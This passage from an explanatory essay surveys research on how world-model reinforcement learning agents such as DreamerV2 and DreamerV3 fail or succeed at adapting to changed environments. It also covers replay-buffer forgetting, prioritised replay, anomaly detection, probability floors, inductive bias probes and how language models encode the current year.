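Wan and colleagues had two agents control a simulated two-jointed arm from small images. Both mastered the first phase but failed the second. When the agents kept all their old data, DreamerV2's model overestimated the reward at T1, and both agents still did badly in the third phase. When the researchers instead emptied the buffer at each change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement, the model learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

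*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) puts the overestimate at about 2.5. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average reward in its data, so it would predict 2.5 if half of its examples of T1 were out of date. The prediction drops below T2's reward of 2 only when fewer than a third of those examples are out of date.

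Dreamer samples sequences from its buffer at random, regardless of when they happened. A reward that was 4 and is now 1 therefore looks the same in training as a reward that is sometimes 4 and sometimes 1. The agent is in much the same position as the Bayesian who kept assuming the coin had a fixed bias after somebody swapped it.

Some agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to networks or stored data. Wan and colleagues also tried three simple agents that kept tables of a small grid world. All three did about equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. One of the others recalculated the value of only the square it was on, so what it learned about T1 never changed its values for squares outside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead as if it would keep behaving as it had in the first phase. Wan and colleagues think the first fault partly explains why MuZero,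 an agent famous for mastering board games, failed the original test.

### Forgetting only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the rule for discarding data. When a new experience arrives and the buffer already holds enough examples from nearby, the agent deletes the oldest of those and keeps everything else. To judge which examples are nearby, it first moves around at random and trains a small network to place two situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

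With this buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, kept an accurate model elsewhere and came close to the best possible score in the second phase. PlaNet also adapted. On a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, a simpler agent adapted with about 30,000 examples stored in this buffer, but not with 4.5 million in an ordinary one.

In a small grid world, agents with very large ordinary buffers adapted briefly, when they had enough new data about T1 to outweigh the old and enough old data about everywhere else. Their performance then declined as examples from inside the zone came to dominate the buffers.

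In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model as well as the data. Their agent groups situations by reward and, in these tests, always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own list of examples and its own part of the network for predicting rewards. When an unexpected reward appears in a group, the agent clears that group's list and retrains only that group's part of the network.

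These agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting, including when the rewards were noisy and the ground near T1 became slippery. A version with three complete models used three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, but one that shared most of the network used about the same amount as an ordinary agent.

This design suits the test well. The agent groups situations by reward and assumes that a surprise affects only one group, which in effect gives a high prior probability to the kind of change the researchers made. It might do much worse if gravity changed everywhere at once. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. They changed only rewards, in places that were easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a goal.

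### Practising on surprises

An agent can also record a change many times without learning from it. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, let an agent based on DreamerV2 explore an empty arena for 500,000 steps and then added a magenta ball. The agent's only task was to seek out what its model couldn't yet predict. After the agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, its model still failed to represent it. The agent took ten times as long to start pushing the ball around as it did when the ball was there from the beginning. Mice, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it appears in a place they already know.

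Random sampling explains much of this. If the buffer holds all 500,000 old steps, then 10,000 steps after the ball appears only about 2% of the training examples are new. Kauvar and colleagues instead gave each stored experience a priority:

priority = c × βᵛ + (|loss| + ε)^α,

where v counts how often the agent has already trained on that experience and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. With their settings, the first term starts at 10,000 and shrinks by 30% with each further use. The agent therefore practises mainly on what is new or what it still gets wrong.

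The agent now interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as before. On three control tasks, the researchers removed a restriction on movement after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, the agent scored 508 on average, compared with 121 for plain DreamerV2. In Crafter, a survival game in which each discovery opens up new ones, the method raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5% to 19.4% (people score about 50%). It made almost no difference to DreamerV3's average on 20 tasks that never change, and Kauvar and colleagues found no sign that the agent forgot older situations.

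### Zero, stale data or too little exploration?

These remedies are good evidence that stale or badly chosen data was the main cause of the failure in these tests. Local forgetting changed what DreamerV2 trained on, and its model then learned the new reward. The architecture could therefore express the changed environment, and ordinary training could find it, so neither had given it zero probability. Too little exploration can't explain the failure, because the second phase puts the agent next to the changed reward in every episode.

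For a new case, the most informative comparison would be between two copies of the world model, one starting with the weights from before the change and the other with random weights. Both would be trained on the same fixed recording of the changed environment, which would cover every region and contain no outdated examples.

- If both learn equally well, the original agent's problem was its data, and researchers could then check whether it had failed to collect the right data or had drowned it in old examples.
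- If only the fresh copy learns, the earlier training did the damage, either by leaving the new environment with a tiny effective prior or through loss of plasticity.
- If neither learns, the architecture or the training procedure is at fault.

The ball experiment comes close to this, but the agent that encountered the ball late had both older weights and a fuller buffer, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

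Exploration matters much more when nothing forces the agent to notice a change. Balloch (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2 on three sudden changes in small grid worlds. In one, a door that had opened with the yellow key now needed the blue one. DreamerV2 recovered faster than PPO, a standard method without a world model, and faster than WorldCloner, an agent that learns explicit rules. In another, harmless lava became harmful, and DreamerV2 again recovered faster than PPO.

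In the third change, deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut to the goal. Dreamer never found it, though WorldCloner and PPO both adapted. The first two changes make the old behaviour fail, so the agent soon runs into the evidence, but the old route still works when lava becomes safe. An agent that expects lava to end the episode has no reason to step on it, so it never collects the data that would correct its model. When Balloch compared exploration methods on a similar change, some found the shortcut and others never did, so an agent can miss the shortcut even if its world model is able to learn. Showing Dreamer recordings of safe crossings would test whether its model can learn that lava is safe.

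### Noticing a change without adapting

A world model with fixed weights can still be used to detect that something is wrong. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated figure walk, then stopped the training and compared the model's predictions for the next 16 steps with what happened. The two matched closely for 500 steps. The researchers then raised gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up, and the prediction error rose with each fall.

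The same check worked on a robot arm, where tripling the elbow's gear ratio raised the average error from about 0.4 to 1.0. It also detected a broomstick hitting a real 600-gram drone. Some other changes produced errors that were hard to tell from noise.

This can show that a model is wrong without supplying a better one, like the check that Gelman and Shalizi recommend to statisticians. DreamerV3 carries a memory of recent observations from step to step, so a network trained under many strengths of gravity might have inferred the new strength from the first stumble. This network had trained under only one, and its predictions kept failing. In a moon-landing game, a push sent the spacecraft so far to one side that the model predicted it would disappear.

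### A floor under the predictions

DreamerV3 has a built-in protection against exact zeros. Its code for each moment consists of several variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. Hafner and colleagues calculate the probability of each value as

0.99 × (the network's own probability) + 0.01 × (1 / number of values).

The 1% is meant to prevent the jumps in training loss that sometimes occurred when the network became too certain. It applies to both the part that encodes observations and the part that predicts the next code.

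*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), a study of how world models generalise, lists 32 variables with 32 values each for the small version of DreamerV3. With these settings, the rule keeps every value's probability at or above 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, so no single variable can add more than about 11.6 bits of log loss. As with fixed share, this minimum holds whatever the past data were.

The guarantee is much weaker for a whole code. The model predicts the 32 variables independently, so a combination with every variable at its floor has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², which is effectively zero. The floor also applies to codes rather than to hypotheses, as Cromwell's rule does, so giving every code some probability doesn't help if no code yet represents a magenta ball.

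The floor can even slow learning. If the network itself gave an outcome a probability of 10⁻⁶ and that outcome occurs, almost all of the outcome's total probability comes from the uniform part, which the weights can't change. The gradient on its logit is then only about 0.003 in size, compared with nearly 1 without the floor. Training methods that rescale small gradients can partly offset this.

Later processing can also remove the floor. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) adapts DreamerV3 to two-player games with hidden information. It keeps the 1% mixture, but when generating imagined games, it deletes any value with a probability below 0.05 and rescales the rest, so that the players don't practise on impossible situations. As a result, many unlikely outcomes have exactly zero probability in the games the players learn from. One version needed a lower cut-off of 0.01 because each real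 opening deal had a probability of only 1/30.

The researchers also measured how much probability the model gives to possible outcomes. At each chance event, they listed the codes the model could generate, decoded them and matched them to the real outcomes. In Leduc poker, a six-card game, the best-tuned version put about 93% of its probability on possible outcomes. The figure was 57% with DreamerV3's usual loss weights and fell to 37% when the researchers removed the pressure on the encoder to produce predictable codes. Even the best version sometimes generated deals in which both players held the same card, because it modeled the two parts of its code as independent.

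Holeček and Lisý trace some of this to the training objective. They prove that in some highly random environments, a model that fails to distinguish the possible outcomes gets a lower loss than an accurate one, so more data would not fix the problem. The rules of their games never changed, but researchers could use the same measure to test how much probability a trained model assigns to a newly possible outcome before retraining, and how quickly that probability then grows.

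### Which laws a model is inclined to assume

A world model can predict well and still be poorly equipped to handle a change. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then used a test they call an inductive bias probe, in which they gave the transformer a few examples of a new problem and looked at how it extrapolated. Many rules fit a few examples, so the way a network extrapolates shows which rules it tends towards.

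The network did not lean towards the forces that Newton's law implies, as it should have if it had learned Newton's mechanics. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its force predictions, they got a law that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the failure persisted in a transformer about the size of GPT-2 with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that its cause was still unclear. It compares the problem to the difference between Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them.

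The probe is useful here because it estimates the network's effective prior separately from the task it was trained on. A network that had learned the law of gravity could reuse it if a planet's mass changed, while one that had learned only the shapes of familiar orbits might have to start again. The network showed only a weak inclination toward Newton's law after a few examples. More examples might overcome this, so the result doesn't establish that the network gave the law zero probability.

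### What year a language model takes it to be

Language models also contain a kind of world model, and the world keeps changing after their training ends. The current year is a simple example. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two measures of the year that models treat as current. The stated year is the one a model gives when asked directly. The tense year is found by having the model continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", and is the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" or "were".

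In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the tense year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average. The researchers then tried to change both the stated year and the tense year with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on a version of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights, that had been trained with a date in its prompt. The stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the tense year matched it only 1.7% of the time and stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every prompt.

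Other models were similarly inconsistent. Qwen3.5-9B always output the year given in its prompt, but its tense year matched that year only 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest Qwen model in the test, had the best result for the tense year, at 53.3%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the Qwen model with 2 billion weights did much better than those with 4 and 9 billion. The test included none of the leading models of 2026, which may do better.

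A model told it is 2041 may still reasonably write "In 2030 there will" if the phrase it is continuing comes from an old document. This might explain some of the failures, but nothing in the prompt suggested that the text was old.

Changing the weights worked better than prompting. The table gives the tense year of OLMo 2 after three kinds of intervention.

| Target year | Prompt | Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates | Direct editing of the weights |
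|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

The architecture does not force an exact zero, since some setting of the weights makes the model write as if it were 2223 (last column). Fine-tuning got close for dates in the next few decades but failed for later ones. However, updating the tense year need not update the stated year, or vice versa. Edits that moved the tense year left the stated year at 2022 or 2023, and edits aimed at the stated year left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the tense year to a consistent mechanism centred on the date in the phrase, but found no such mechanism for the stated year.
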